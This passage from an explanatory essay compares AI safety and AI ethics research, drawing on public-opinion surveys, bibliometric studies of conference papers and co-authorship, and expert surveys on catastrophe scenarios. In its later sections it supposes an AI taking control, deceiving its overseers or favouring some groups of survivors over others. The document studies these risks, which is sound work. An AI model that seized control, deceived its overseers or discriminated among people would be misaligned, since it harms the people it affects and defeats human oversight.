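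Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the smokescreen claim in experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025. They showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them more to begin with. Friedrich's preliminary study, which Häggström cites, suggested the same. Neither result rules out that the two concerns compete for political attention or for money, since a grant spent on one can't be spent on the other.

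Polls often ask about only one of the dangers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI, but that doesn't show how they would rank those threats against discrimination. When people choose from a list of harms, false information tends to come near the top. Researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues and members of the British public in a 2023 government survey most often picked the same three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares the public with people who work on AI, inaccurate information is also among the most pressing concerns. Only 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners in that study had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact.

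### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe?

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. That year they overtook ethics papers, of which there were 1,213.

Ethics research grew too, from 318 papers in 2020, and its share of all papers rose slightly. This counts against the strongest version of the smokescreen claim, that safety research grows by shrinking ethics research. But it doesn't show how much ethics research there would have been if safety research hadn't grown. At the seven technical conferences, the share of papers on ethics had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

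Silva and Oduro's main finding is that safety papers rarely mention race. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention it, 6 of them only in passing, and none names Black communities. Most of the 254 papers that focus on race appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of the papers in the study.

They interpret this using the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as though he were humanity as a whole. They argue that whoever defines AI safety decides whose wellbeing stands for everyone's, and therefore which people's harm counts as catastrophe rather than bias. They cite Hinton's and Tegmark's rankings as examples. They also point out that most AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but not for racial discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

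They acknowledge that their definitions produce part of this split. A paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem for advanced AI. To get around this, they use three measures that they say don't depend on the classification. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it, because counting papers about racial bias as ethics leaves fewer safety papers that mention race.

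Their evidence about vocabulary is better. They recorded separately whether each abstract described racial harm in the language of safety or of ethics, and only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers used safety language. Several of the other 251 had found that safety measures, such as toxic-language filters, harmed speakers of African American English. That seems like a safety problem, since the filters exist to protect people.

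Only 246 of the safety papers, about 11%, mention harm to people or social groups of any kind, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Many safety papers are about the inner workings of a model and may have little reason to mention race. So the absence of race from these abstracts doesn't by itself show that the researchers care less about Black people.

A safety researcher could also reply that extinction would kill people of every group, so preventing it would save Black people's lives along with everyone else's, even if nobody names them. This is a good reply if the danger is an AI that gives no weight to anyone. It's much weaker if some people survive, because an AI or a dictator could then favour some of them over others. Researchers who never ask which groups an AI neglects would be poorly prepared for that.

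The reply also relies on most safety papers being about preventing extinction, and many may not be. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. Interpretability, attempts to break models' safeguards, and alignment training made up 72% of the total. Some of that work may help prevent extinction, but much of it would be just as useful to a company that only wanted a more reliable chatbot.

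### Two fields that rarely meet

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with people from their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and the separation grew when Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors.

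When papers were sorted by keywords, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Many researchers may therefore be less specialised than the 83.1% suggests, even if their co-authors mostly come from one field.

Roytburg and Miller think two objections help keep the fields separate. Ethics researchers object that work on speculative risks postpones justice for people whom AI already harms. Engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. The health ministry would face both objections. Southern patients can't wait for a complete theory of alignment, but an engineer told to "treat the South fairly" wouldn't know which errors to reduce, and some reasonable definitions of fairness conflict.

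Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field's concerns and combined them with those of its own field. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side.

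The study describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but it also gives the lowest engagement score to papers that never mention the other field. A paper on faster ways to detect biased loan decisions might have no reason to mention AI safety. The small number of attacks is more informative than the disengagement scores. Aaronson had heard that the two communities despised each other, but fewer than 1% of these papers were openly hostile. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational than safety papers, which fits Häggström's impression that the ethics side was telling the safety side to be quiet.

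Both fields also study opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with these shared problems, without expecting either side to adopt the other's philosophy. A tool that reveals an AI's actual goals would help the health ministry's auditors both if the AI undervalued Southerners and if it aimed only to close files.

### Can any of this show which failure is likelier?

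Publication counts don't show whether a superintelligence is more likely to build unfair societies or to cause human extinction. Silva and Oduro's study includes 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, about 63 times the number on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. But researchers can measure bias in existing systems, while nobody has a superintelligence to study. The counts are more useful for finding gaps. Few papers connect the two fields, so there is probably little research on an AI that is both powerful enough to take control and inclined to favour some people over others.

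Expert opinion is somewhat better evidence. It shows that belief in a substantial chance of extinction or disempowerment extends beyond a few eccentrics, and that many of the same researchers also take inequality and authoritarian control seriously. But these researchers are experts in building AI, not in forecasting, and their forecasts shift quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines even odds of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

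A more useful survey, conducted by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett in 2021, asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The researchers then divided the probability among scenarios that included takeover by a superintelligence, a gradual loss of control, war and deliberate misuse. They disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most had little confidence in their own answers.

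Even those scenarios don't quite match the two failures, because a takeover could leave survivors and misuse could kill everyone. Researchers could instead ask survey respondents whether anyone would be alive a century after an AI took control and, if so, whether the AI or its owners would treat the survivors equally. Greenblatt has estimated how often a takeover would lead to extinction, which is a version of the first question, but that estimate is one person's guess.
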